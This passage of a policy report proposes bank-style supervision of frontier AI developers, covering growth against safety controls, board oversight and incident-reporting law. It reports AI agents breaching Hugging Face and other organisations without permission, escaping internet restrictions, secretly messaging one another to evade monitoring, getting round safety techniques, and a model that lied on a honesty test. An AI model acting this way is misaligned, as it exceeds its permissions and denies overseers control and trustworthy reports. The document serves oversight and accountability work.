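Another assumption is technical. Thezvi reads the core of Anthropic's business plan as using AI to build better AI, and says the company claims it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. If this reading is right, Anthropic's commercial success depends on one of the activities that most worry safety researchers.

Plans can also fail because the firm grows faster than expected. According to Clubic's *"It surprised us"* (2026), Amodei said that Anthropic had planned its capacity for tenfold growth a year, but that revenue and usage grew at an annualised rate of about eightyfold in the first quarter of 2026. That is the difference between growing by a little under 80 per cent each quarter and roughly tripling.

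The shortage of capacity probably contributed to Anthropic's third-quarter operating loss. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that Anthropic spent $5.0 billion that quarter on computing power hired at short notice, which costs significantly more than capacity under its long contracts. This spending and a $2.0 billion charge for matching donations turned a second-quarter operating profit of $974 million into a loss.

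Anthropic could solve its computing shortage with money. A developer that sizes its safety teams from the same mistaken forecast has a harder problem, because it takes months to hire and train people who can judge whether a model is dangerous. Supervisors should therefore ask a firm how its controls would work if it grew at twice the planned rate, and at half that rate.

### Finding the commitments that make delay expensive

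A supervisor who wants a developer to postpone a model should know beforehand what the delay would cost, because the firm will argue about it. The biggest costs are contracts for computing power. The amounts below come from The Indian Express, Rijo and Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026).

| Supplier | Anthropic's commitment | Terms that affect a delay |
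|---|---|---|
| Google | About $121.3 billion | Largely owed whether or not Anthropic uses the capacity |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion, May 2026 to April 2036 | Largely owed whether or not Anthropic uses the capacity |
| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | Largely owed whether or not Anthropic uses the capacity |
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion, at about $3.1 billion a month once all capacity arrives | Either side can cancel with 90 days' notice after initial periods ending in early 2027 |

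The last column matters more than the totals. The SpaceXAI contracts are the largest after Google's, but Anthropic will soon be able to leave them with three months' notice, so they put less pressure on it than the Microsoft contract does. A supervisor who knew the dates could use them to time a difficult conversation.

Under contracts like these, delaying a new model costs less than it first appears. The $70.7 billion due by September 2027 works out at about $5.9 billion a month, but a month's delay would not waste all of that, because customers would still be using the old models on the same machines. The firm would lose the revenue the new model would have earned, plus any customers who leave for a rival in the meantime. The firm should have an estimate of that loss, and the supervisor should ask to see how the firm worked it out.

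Revenue targets add to the pressure once investors have heard them, as OpenAI's investors reportedly have. A share listing may add to it too. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November at a price that valued the company at around $1.5 trillion. The listing and a linked private sale raised more than $107 billion. A listed company reports its results every quarter, so shareholders will quickly notice a postponed release. But Anthropic's founders hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters, and the company has a legal duty to weigh its public purpose against shareholders' financial interests. By December its shares had been trading for only a few weeks, too short a time to tell whether the listing has changed any decision about safety. Regulators may do better to watch a firm in the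 months before it lists, when it most wants good news, and OpenAI may list as early as 2027.

### Comparing the growth of exposure with the growth of controls

Exposure here means the amount of activity that could go wrong, such as the number of customers or of actions AI agents take inside the company. Controls are whatever the firm uses to catch problems. The supervisor chooses a measure of each and checks whether they grow at the same rate.

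Suppose a developer's agents take 1 million actions a month on its internal systems, and its reviewers check 400,000 of them, or 40 per cent. Over the next year the agents' activity grows eightfold and the firm increases its review capacity by half. The reviewers now check 600,000 actions out of 8 million:

40% × 1.5 ÷ 8 = 7.5%

If both grow at a steady rate, the year looks like this.

| Month | Agent actions | Actions reviewed | Share reviewed | Reviews needed to stay at 40% |
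|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 | 400,000 | 40% | 400,000 |
| 4 | 2,000,000 | 458,000 | 23% | 800,000 |
| 8 | 4,000,000 | 524,000 | 13% | 1,600,000 |
| 12 | 8,000,000 | 600,000 | 7.5% | 3,200,000 |

The firm could truthfully report that it had expanded its review team by 50 per cent, but to keep reviewing 40 per cent of actions it would have needed 3.2 million reviews a month, more than five times what it had. Unreviewed actions rose from 600,000 to 7.4 million a month. More than half of the fall in the share reviewed came in the first four months, so a supervisor who visited once a year would find out after most of the fall had happened.

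The firm may reasonably reply that only 5 per cent of the actions could do serious harm and that it has a filter to pick those out. If so, 400,000 actions would need checking at the end of the year, and the reviewers could read every one. The risk would then depend on what the filter misses, so the supervisor should ask the firm to have people check a random sample of the actions the filter did not flag. The firm might also use AI systems as reviewers, since their number could grow as fast as the number of agents. Developers will probably end up doing this, but a reviewer built on the same model as the agent may share its faults.

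The public figures for Anthropic allow only a rough comparison. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports that the company's trailing twelve-month revenue grew by about 1,200 per cent in the year to September 2026, while its headcount grew by about 170 per cent, to roughly 5,300. Investors like this gap because it means more revenue per employee. A supervisor would see it as a reason to ask for better data, since revenue is a crude measure of exposure and total headcount is an even cruder measure of controls.

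### Five ways growth could make an AI developer less safe

At a bank, growth usually leads to losses because the bank lends to worse borrowers or charges too little for the risk. At an AI developer, growth could raise risk in several ways, and the evidence for them varies a lot.

**Shorter testing.** A developer in a hurry may give its evaluators less time. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic acknowledges new models could arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them, but this is a warning about the future. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written by Gallagher for the Midas Project, which tracks developers' safety policies, describes the nearest thing to a documented case. On 12 February 2026, Google released an update to Gemini 3's "Deep Think" mode that more than doubled Gemini 3 Pro's score on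 a reasoning test. Google's spokesperson first said the earlier model's evaluations applied, and later that the company had done additional ones. That casts doubt on what Google tested, but it doesn't show that growth shortened the testing. A developer's record of testing days per model would answer the question. None has turned up, but a supervisor could get one by asking.

**Wider deployment.** The number of customers who spend at least $100,000 a year with Anthropic rose from just over 950 to more than 11,900 in the twelve months to September 2026. Each new customer adds another chance of misuse or an unforeseen accident. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026) quotes Anthropic's admission that it may discover some of a model's capabilities only after release. In September 2025, Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using its coding tool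 to try to break into about 30 organisations, and a few of the attempts succeeded. This case shows what wide access can lead to, but it happened before most of the growth in 2026, so it doesn't show that risk has risen in proportion to that growth.

**Heavier internal use of agents** is the route with the clearest trend. Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*, reports that the models also do a growing part of the company's research, including its safety research, and that Anthropic thinks misaligned behaviour could undermine that work. The company adds that its models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". In its November amendment, it said it might "imminently"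 reach the level in its safety framework at which AI is dramatically speeding up progress. Growth of this kind is more worrying than growth in customers because it can weaken the controls themselves.

**Growth may spread safety staff thinner.** The headcount figures are consistent with this, but they cover everyone from researchers to salespeople, so Anthropic might have tripled its safety teams or kept them the same size. No dated count of safety staff has turned up for Anthropic or its main rivals, so this remains a plausible guess. Of the ways growth could raise risk, it is also the easiest to check. The supervisor should ask every quarter for the number of people in each safety function and the number of models and products they cover.

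**Safety rules loosened to match rivals.** The evidence is stronger here than for the other four because a company has itself attributed its decision to competition.

### Anthropic's change to its pause pledge

Until February 2026, Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, committed the company to pause if a model reached a given level of capability before the matching safeguards were ready. Version 3.0 removed that commitment on 24 February and, according to the blog post *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, replaced it with a roadmap of nonbinding goals, regular reports on risk and outside review in certain cases. Anthropic now describes some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

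*The Trillion-Dollar Pause* points out that Anthropic raised $30 billion in the same month. This is weak evidence, since a company growing this fast is nearly always raising money or about to. Better evidence comes from Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, who told *TIME* that it made no sense for the company to bind itself alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". Gallagher also cites Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, who predicted in July 2024 that companies would drop such policies once they became inconvenient, because the investors and computing suppliers who pay for training would not put up with them.

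Another reason, according to Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, was that it had created enormous pressure to declare that Anthropic's models lacked dangerous capabilities. Admitting to such capabilities, he said, would have meant a ruinous slowdown. He did not think the company had made unreasonable judgements as a result. But if he is right about the pressure, a strict pledge that a company enforces on itself can make its self-reports less honest, and weakening the pledge might make them more honest.

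This is a real argument for changing the policy, but it also supports having a supervisor. If an outside body decided whether a model had crossed the line, and applied the same line to every developer, a company could report bad news without giving its rivals an advantage. The February change left the company free to decide for itself when to stop, which removed the pressure to misjudge a model by removing most of the consequences of crossing the line.

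Other developers kept their rules but interpreted them loosely. xAI's framework of August 2025 barred the release of any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. Gallagher reports that a week later xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9 per cent, arguing that the limit did not apply to coding models. A supervisor who checked only for changes to the text of safety frameworks would have missed this.

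### When developers stopped anyway

Commercial pressure did not prevent several pauses in AI development in 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that the company stopped part of the training of its latest models for two weeks after its agents broke into the systems of the AI model host Hugging Face in July. OpenAI also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. In September another agent got past restrictions on internet access during training. OpenAI then said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

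Anthropic suspended some cybersecurity tests and its riskier training exercises after its models entered other organisations' systems without permission. Separately, it delayed the first stage of training a new model by more than a month to improve its protection against theft.

Most of these pauses followed an incident, and they lasted weeks. The companies kept selling their existing models throughout. The pauses are good evidence that a developer will stop after something has gone wrong, but weaker evidence that it will stop beforehand.

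Two of the decisions are harder to explain away. Anthropic's delay over theft was a precaution, as nobody is known to have stolen the model. OpenAI shelved the public release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because it did not reliably stay within the limits it had been given in internal tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). OpenAI was trying to raise money ahead of Anthropic's listing at the time, so a supervisor who assumed that commercial pressure always wins would have expected it to release the model.

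Growth also pays for safety work. Evaluators, security engineers and computing power for tests are expensive, and a small developer short of cash could afford little of this. But a firm may not spend much of the new money on safety, so the supervisor should ask how much it does spend, alongside its total spending.

Money also lets a developer wait. At the end of June 2026 Anthropic had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments, nearly twice the commitments due in the year to September 2027, and the listing and private sale have since brought in roughly $100 billion more. A supervisor could ask a developer in this position to state in writing how many months it could postpone its next model without breaching a financing agreement. The best time to ask would be while the firm has plenty of cash and hasn't committed to a launch date.

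## Assessing the board and management

A developer with enough cash to postpone a model may still never do so if nobody gives the order. The supervisor therefore needs to know who makes the big decisions, what information they receive beforehand, and whether anyone can overrule them.

### What supervisors expect of a board

The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Board of Directors' Effectiveness*, issued in February 2021, describes five things that good boards do at US banking groups with at least $100 billion in assets: they set a clear strategy and decide how much risk the firm may take, tell managers what information the board needs, hold senior managers to account, protect the independence of the risk and audit staff, and keep their own membership and committees fit for the job. According to Debevoise's *Federal Reserve Board Finalizes Board Effectiveness Guidance* (2021), examiners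 would use these five points to rate a firm's governance and controls, and the Federal Reserve wanted to separate the directors' job from the managers' more clearly than before.

Several passages concern growth. Before a firm enters a new line of business, an effective board weighs the added risk and reviews the improvements in controls that the firm will need. It regularly does the same for growth in existing businesses. Directors also hear from the risk and internal audit staff when they discuss expansion. The Silicon Valley Bank director who said that controls always lag growth had more or less given up on this responsibility.

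The board should also set a "risk appetite", meaning the total amount and the types of risk it will accept to reach the firm's goals. This has to be detailed enough for the chief risk officer to turn it into limits. A developer's board could decide, for example, that no AI agent may change live systems unless people review a set share of its actions. A promise to "take safety seriously" is too vague to serve as a limit, because nobody could show that the firm had breached it.

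When setting pay, an effective board approves financial and nonfinancial goals for the chief executive and the heads of business lines, but only nonfinancial goals for the chief risk officer and the chief audit executive. An AI developer's board would fail this test if it tied the head of safety's bonus to the number of models shipped.

### How the Dutch central bank examines a board

The American guidance is clearer about what directors should do than about how an outsider could tell whether they do it. *Supervision of Behaviour & Culture*, a handbook from the Dutch central bank, De Nederlandsche Bank (DNB), fills much of that gap. DNB's examiners include psychologists.

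The examiners pick one important decision, such as a merger or a new product, and reconstruct how the board reached it. This is a good method because it makes directors recall specifics, such as who objected to a merger. Asked in general terms, nearly every director will claim to challenge the chief executive. The examiners read the minutes and the scenarios the board considered, and ask each director to fill in a self-assessment, though some find this so strange that they send a curriculum vitae instead. Then they interview directors and staff, and compare each person's formal role in the decision with what that person actually did. Sometimes they also survey employees.

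Two examiners may also sit in on a board meeting, where they pay more attention to how people behave than to what they discuss. At one meeting, the chief executive and the finance chief whispered to each other while the chairman spoke, and another director stared at the ceiling. All the directors later admitted that they did not trust one another. DNB acknowledges that one meeting is not enough to draw major conclusions, so it usually observes the board late in the examination, to check the impression it has already formed. Directors presumably also behave better than usual when examiners are in the room.

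Too much politeness can also be a warning sign. On one board, the directors kept using the word "respect". When the examiners asked each of them why, they found that the directors were still getting to know each other and were too courteous to criticise one another plainly. VoxEU lists other patterns that worry DNB, such as executives who dominate decisions, boards split into two camps that each pursue their own interests, and senior managers who keep their opinions to themselves.

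To reach a rating, each examiner first sorts their own findings. The team then looks for patterns and accepts a conclusion only if several methods support it. Colleagues who took no part in the examination, including some from the other Dutch financial regulator, challenge the findings. The team settles on a rating, which these colleagues also challenge.

DNB rates a board red, orange or green, based partly on whether the board recognises its own faults. A board is red if it does not recognise its risky behaviour, and DNB then demands changes quickly and compels them if it has to. An orange board has serious weaknesses that have usually not yet led to major financial problems. DNB regards this as the hardest case, because it has to persuade directors to fix something that has not visibly hurt them. A green board gives no cause for concern.

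### The same procedure at an AI developer

A supervisor of an AI developer should reconstruct two decisions, one to go ahead with a release despite doubts and one to stop a release or training run. OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra or Anthropic's delay of a training run to improve its protection against theft would suit as the second. If the supervisor found that a chief executive had ordered the stop alone and told the directors a week later, that would be a reason to trust the chief executive but not the board.

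| What to request | What to look for |
|---|---|
| Minutes of the board and its committees, with the papers attached | How long directors discussed the decision, who objected, and what changed as a result |
| The safety team's original report, and the version that reached the directors | Warnings that became milder or disappeared on the way up |
| Every launch or training run that the firm refused, delayed or changed in the past two years | Who decided, and on what evidence |
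| Pay criteria for the chief executive and the heads of product and safety | Rewards for launch dates or revenue, and whether a safety failure costs anyone money |
| Budget requests from the safety and audit teams, and the amounts approved | Requests that the board never saw |

Comparing the two versions of the report would have been useful at Silicon Valley Bank, whose directors heard about the liquidity problem late.

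The supervisor should interview the directors separately, then the chief executive, the heads of product and safety, and some of the people who ran the tests. The Federal Reserve expects directors to talk to staff below the chief executive's direct reports, so the supervisor can fairly ask each director when they last did so. The supervisor should also ask each person interviewed who could have stopped the release and what would have led that person to stop it. If everyone names someone different, probably nobody could have stopped it.

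Regulators should find the people who objected and check what they say. Supervisors never properly investigated the warning from Dr Smith, the HBOS risk specialist, who might have been both disappointed and right.

The most useful meetings for regulators to observe are the one where executives decide on a release and the next meeting of the board or its safety committee. Observation should come near the end of the assessment, as in the Dutch method.

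A rating might rest on evidence like the following. A developer's safety team writes a 60-page report that recommends two more weeks of testing. The directors receive a six-page summary that calls the remaining risk manageable and omits the recommendation. The minutes record ten minutes of discussion and no objections. In interviews, the head of safety assumes the directors knew what she had recommended, but three directors say nobody asked for more time.

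The documents and the interviews both show that the safety team's warning did not reach the board. If the directors are alarmed when they compare the full report with the summary they received, and order managers to send them the full report in future, the supervisor might rate the board orange. If they reply that the summary was fine because nothing went wrong, red would be more appropriate.

### A committee that can stop a launch

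A company can set up a risk committee in a week, and may do so mainly for appearances. *Who Can Say No?* lists what a company should have to show before anyone believes it can stop a system. The company should name a person with the authority to stop it, give the date the arrangement takes effect, publish a number that someone else can measure, and point to a stop that somebody has used or tested under independent observation. It should also disclose if it has never stopped anything.

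The number of launches the committee stops is hard to interpret, because a high number may mean that the committee is alert or that the teams below it do poor work. The paper suggests counting the decisions that changed after somebody challenged them instead. A committee that delayed three launches and approved the rest unchanged may have less influence than one that never stopped a launch but had most of the plans rewritten.

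The supervisor can usually find out from a few records which kind of committee a developer has.

| Question | Record to check | Sign that the committee only advises |
|---|---|---|
| Can it stop a launch without the chief executive's agreement? | Its charter | It may only "review" or "recommend" |
| Does it see the evidence in time? | The date of the safety report, and the date on which the firm promised the model to customers | The promise came first |
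| Has it changed a decision? | Launch plans before and after its meetings | Every plan passed unchanged |
| Can anyone overrule it? | A log of overrides | The chief executive can, and nobody keeps a log |
| Who appoints and removes its members? | The company's bylaws | The executives it oversees |
| Does it have its own advisers? | Its budget | All its information comes from managers |

If the committee has never stopped a launch, the supervisor could ask for a rehearsal. The day before a planned release, the committee would receive an invented but alarming test result, and the supervisor would time how long it took until the release was actually halted. If the committee needed three days to find a quorum, the developer would learn this before a real emergency.

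### What the developers' own documents promise

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the safety frameworks of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework scored zero on a criterion it did not mention and 100 per cent on one it met to the highest standard. Firm commitments scored higher than statements about what a company "may" do. Two more researchers then checked that the scores were consistent across companies.

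Overall scores were poor, ranging from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18. On oversight by a board risk committee, OpenAI and the South Korean company Naver scored 90 per cent, Anthropic scored 25, and the other nine companies scored 10 or below.

Ten of the twelve companies scored at least 50 per cent for describing how they decide whether to go ahead with a model, but few had said which directors could reverse that decision.

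OpenAI earned its score for its Safety and Security Committee, a board committee that can demand reports from managers and review their decisions, which the board can reverse. State attorneys general have also imposed conditions on the board. OpenAI also has a Safety Advisory Group of its own staff, which reviews test results and makes recommendations, but the company's leaders can decide without it. The board is therefore the real check on management, and a supervisor should first ask whether it has ever used its power.

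The study's main limit is that it scored documents rather than conduct. A company may do more or less than it writes down. Microsoft and Google have large boards with long experience of committees, whatever their frameworks leave out. xAI, on the other hand, released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual summary of a model's tests and limits, although it had promised in its framework to share evaluation results. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and that they measured whether a commitment was present, not whether it was any good. SaferAI, where they work, helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati firm that came third in the study.

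Naver's 90 per cent illustrates the problem. The study bases it on a statement that the board, or a risk management committee, makes the final decisions. Naver's directors may examine each model closely, but they could also approve everything in five minutes without breaking that commitment. A supervisor can best use the study as a list of claims to check.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

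Anthropic has a body outside its board, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, that no other company in the study could match. When Anthropic announced the Trust in 2023, it said that trustees with no financial stake in the company would choose some of its directors and, in time, a majority. Under its May 2025 safety policy, the company also consulted the Trust on changes to the policy, sent it reports on models' capabilities and safeguards, and was to send it each decision to deploy a model before going ahead. Stelling and colleagues scored this arrangement at 75 per cent.

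The Trust is consulted, but nothing in the policy as described lets it stop a launch. Its main power is choosing directors, which is serious but slow, since trustees who disliked a release in March might have to wait for a vacancy on the board. They could still influence the company before then, because executives tend to listen to the people who choose their bosses.

Anthropic has since rewritten its safety policy and listed its shares, so a supervisor should check what the Trust can do now. The supervisor should ask how many directors the Trust has chosen, whether shareholders can change its powers, and whether the trustees have ever objected to a release.

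The supervisor should also consider how the Trust works alongside the founders and their voting majority. In a report by Starling Insights, Steven Maijoor of DNB said that staff may be less willing to speak up when the chief executive is also the dominant shareholder. The risk may be smaller at Anthropic because its founders share control. In its May 2025 policy, the company also let staff report breaches anonymously and promised not to use contracts to stop them from raising safety concerns in public. A supervisor could judge whether staff trust the system by checking how many reports have come in and what happened to them.

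### Internal audit that reports to the board

Directors who can stop a launch also need enough information to judge when to do so. OpenAI's framework scored 90 per cent for its board committee but zero for internal audit, which suggests that its directors may depend on managers' reports about their own performance.

Internal auditors work for the company but report directly to its board on whether its governance, risk management and controls are effective. Jonas Schuett proposed internal audit for frontier developers in 2024. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) suggest that auditors could examine models, the systems around them (such as access controls and monitoring) or the way the company makes decisions.

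Checking a model gives the most direct evidence about dangerous capabilities, but it needs scarce specialists, and the findings go out of date as people find new ways round the safeguards. Checking governance costs less, and its findings last longer. An auditor could start by checking whether each of the last ten releases followed the company's own procedure. This needs hardly any machine-learning expertise, and a board that doesn't already know the answer lacks basic information about the company.

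An annual audit would be too slow for much of the rest. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days, so roughly three would appear between annual audits. They suggest auditing different subjects at different frequencies. They also favour a permanent chief audit executive inside the company who brings in outside specialists when needed, because the company can then give each auditor only the secret information the work requires.

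Companies can sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to help show that they comply with the AI Act. According to Gomez and colleagues, the code's eighth commitment requires a signatory to assign and document responsibility for assessing whether its handling of systemic risks is adequate, and the results must go to the board or an equivalent body. The company can have either its own staff or an outside firm do the assessment.

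The weak point is auditors' independence, which Schuett warned they might struggle to keep in fast-moving companies run by their founders. Banks try to protect their auditors through a board committee that meets the chief audit executive directly and supports the audit budget. A supervisor could ask whether such a committee ever meets the auditor without the chief executive present, and who would have to approve the auditor's dismissal.

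### The White House accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the voluntary White House accord in September 2026. Its four layers of checks include internal controls, an outside auditor and an independent committee of the board. Google DeepMind, Meta, Nvidia and xAI each scored 10 per cent or less for board oversight of AI risk in the framework study, so judging by their frameworks, they would have to build such a committee almost from nothing.

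It is too early to say whether the companies have kept their promises, because none of their deadlines has passed and the oversight committee has until 31 January 2027 to meet.

The supervisor can already decide what would count as keeping the accord's commitments. A committee that convened on 30 January only to hear a presentation would meet the deadline, so the supervisor should ask for the committee's charter, and in particular whether its members can stop a launch over the chief executive's objection. The accord is voluntary, so a company could refuse to answer, but a refusal would be worth recording.

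### Whether management ratings predict trouble

Many bankers dislike management ratings, and they have a reasonable complaint. Two examiners can watch the same meeting and disagree about whether the chairman is firm or overbearing, and a bank would struggle to appeal a rating based on such an impression. Assessing the atmosphere in the boardroom also leaves examiners less time for capital and liquidity, which they can measure.

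US regulators have moved towards this view. The Federal Reserve grades large banks on three components, and there are two failing grades. Since a rule change in November 2025, a bank can still count as "well managed" if it gets the milder failing grade on one component, even if that component is governance and controls. A month before the change, two other federal bank regulators proposed reserving formal findings mainly for problems that could materially harm a bank's finances.

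In a conference presentation on the Dutch method, Scholten (2015) argued that risky behaviour may be visible while the finances still look healthy, and that behaviour helps to predict financial performance. DNB makes the same argument in *Supervision of governance, behaviour and culture*, and says it knows this from experience.

Experience has some value as evidence, but neither source gives figures. DNB had completed about 50 examinations by 2015, according to its *Moving from reflex to reflection*. DNB could compare how often the boards it rated red and the boards it rated green later got into trouble. A comparison with banks it never examined would be less useful, because DNB chooses which banks to examine partly on signs that something is wrong.

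The failures of Silicon Valley Bank and HBOS give mixed support to DNB's argument. In both cases management was weak early on, as the argument would predict, but supervisors did not recognise it in time. At Silicon Valley Bank, they issued findings on governance ten months before the bank failed, but only after years of rating its management satisfactory. At HBOS, the supervisor's good opinion of the managers did real damage.

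DNB concedes that every examiner has biases, so it combines several methods and invites outsiders to challenge the findings. It also argues that perceptions matter because people act on them. If staff think the chief executive punishes critics, they will keep quiet whether or not it is true. These are good answers to the charge that examiners are merely giving opinions, but several examiners can share the same bias, particularly when they all like the managers.

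The complaint about neglecting measurable risks is much weaker for AI developers, because they have no equivalent of a capital ratio. The worry about subjectivity is more serious for the same reason, since a supervisor has no hard number against which to check a judgment of the people in charge. Maijoor is himself careful not to focus too much on culture, and prefers to start from how governance affects behaviour. A supervisor of AI developers would likewise do well to start with facts that two examiners could agree on, such as who holds the votes, what the directors received before a launch and what they changed. Impressions from interviews and meetings can then suggest where to investigate further. A poor rating should lead to specific demands, such as sending directors the full safety report, but supervisors should never check a company's figures less often because of a good rating.

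## What AI developers must report, and what the reports missed in 2026

Supervisors usually first learn about a developer from the reports the law requires it to send. California and the European Union already require frontier developers to report certain incidents, and New York soon will too. But when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, California's law did not require OpenAI to tell the state.

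### What each set of rules requires

California's SB 53 obliges developers to report "critical safety incidents". California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines four kinds:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this "results in death or bodily injury";
- "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk";
- "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury";
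- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of "more than 50 people", or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of a few listed acts, such as carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or evading its developer's control. Only the deception category can apply when nobody has been harmed, and it excludes deception during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior".

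New York's RAISE Act uses the same four categories, according to the text published by the New York State Senate. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* notes that it gives developers 72 hours to report, compared with 15 days in California. California's deadline starts running when the developer discovers the incident, so a company with alarming logs that nobody has interpreted could say it has discovered nothing. New York's can start when the company learns enough facts to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, which makes it harder to gain time by putting off that conclusion.

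The incident rules in the EU's Code of Practice, available in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, cover events in which a model directly or indirectly led to one of several kinds of serious harm. One is "a serious cybersecurity breach", for which the rules set no minimum number of victims or amount of damage. Companies that sign the code promise to track and report incidents throughout "the entire model lifecycle", which includes development before release.

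| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU, Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Four kinds of critical safety incident, most of which require death, injury or catastrophic harm | The same four kinds | Serious harm that a model led to, including a serious cybersecurity breach |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the company determines, or has facts to reasonably believe, that an incident occurred | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
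| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | Office within the Department of Financial Services | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
| Training and testing | Only if the event meets the definition | Only if the event meets the definition | Yes |
| Internal use | Same incident rules, plus a summary of risk assessments every three months or on a schedule the developer sets | Same incident rules, plus a summary every three months or on a schedule the office agrees to | Yes |
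| Near misses | No, except some cases of deception | No, except some cases of deception | Only as supporting data in a report on a serious incident |

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, both states shorten the deadline to 24 hours and require the developer to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

The EU also asks for much more detail than the two states. A first report must cover the harm, the chain of events and the company's response. The company then sends an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report with a root cause analysis within 60 days of resolving it. The states require only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" and a note on whether the incident involved internal use.

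### Why the Hugging Face attack fell below California's threshold

Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that, according to the state, the attack did not meet the reporting threshold. The likely reason, given the definition, is that the attack caused no known deaths or injuries and no known damage close to $1 billion.

It is less clear whether the deception category applied. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, investigated the attack and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board. An official could have called this deception to escape monitoring, but would also have had to find that catastrophic risk had materially increased and that OpenAI had not designed the evaluation to elicit such behaviour. A cybersecurity test is meant to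 elicit hacking, but hardly secret cooperation between the agents taking it. A reasonable official could have decided either way. Under SB 53, the developer makes this judgement first, when it decides whether to file a report.

The EU code was much clearer that the incident had to be reported, because a break-in at another company fits its description of a serious cybersecurity breach. OpenAI did notify EU authorities, according to Zaheed Kara's September 2026 policy brief for GovAI, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*.

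California's legislators had chosen the narrow definition. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists the changes they made to the bill to address opponents' concerns. One limited certain categories of incident to those that "actually result in harm". Others dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and made developers' assessments of internal use confidential.

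The level of harm at which the law requires a report was a larger obstacle to reporting the attack than the law's coverage of models in training and testing, which much of the later discussion was about. The law already covers these models to some extent, because its definition of catastrophic risk includes risks from a model's development. It might not cover a model early in training that has not yet used 10^26 operations, the threshold for a frontier model. But if legislators extended the law to all training and testing without changing the level of harm, a developer could still have no duty to report a repeat of the Hugging Face attack.

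### OpenAI asks for a stronger law

In August, OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53, a law it had once opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*). It wanted the law to require developers to monitor models in training or evaluation for "potential serious incidents", which it defined as conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information (Engadget, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). OpenAI also asked for stronger protections against models that circumvent a developer's own security.

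A duty to monitor would be an improvement, because a company can't report what it has not seen. The word "could" might also make the definition cover some failed attempts. But the definition is narrow. It would exclude an agent that switched off its developer's monitoring, because that would not compromise a third party's information. It may also exclude an agent that slipped malicious code into a public software project, which GovAI says agents have tried to do.

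OpenAI had a commercial reason to want the change. It had already disclosed the attack and received bad publicity for it, and a common rule would require its rivals to look for similar events in their own tests. The company also suggested that state laws could become the basis of a national standard.

OpenAI published the request on 21 August, only ten days before California's legislative session ended, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*. The definition of an incident does not appear to have changed since. The governor signed two AI safety bills in September, but CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* describes them as rules for outside auditors.

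New York may be able to collect reports of near misses without a new law. Its office can consider additional reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency, and it could try to use this power from 2027. A developer might object that the legislature defined incidents narrowly on purpose, so the office would have a stronger case if it asked for regular counts of near misses without changing the legal definition of an incident.

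### When the companies, the authorities and the public found out

GovAI points out that the public learned of the recent incidents from independent researchers, government testers, the AI companies and the companies their agents had breached. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 gives the main dates of the Hugging Face attack, and Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) gives the main dates of the Anthropic incidents.

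All the dates in the table are from 2026, and "not given" marks those that the accounts leave out.

| Incident | Event | Developer knew | Authority told | Public knew | Who brought it to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents and Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | EU notified, date not given | 16 July for the breach; later in July for OpenAI's role | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |
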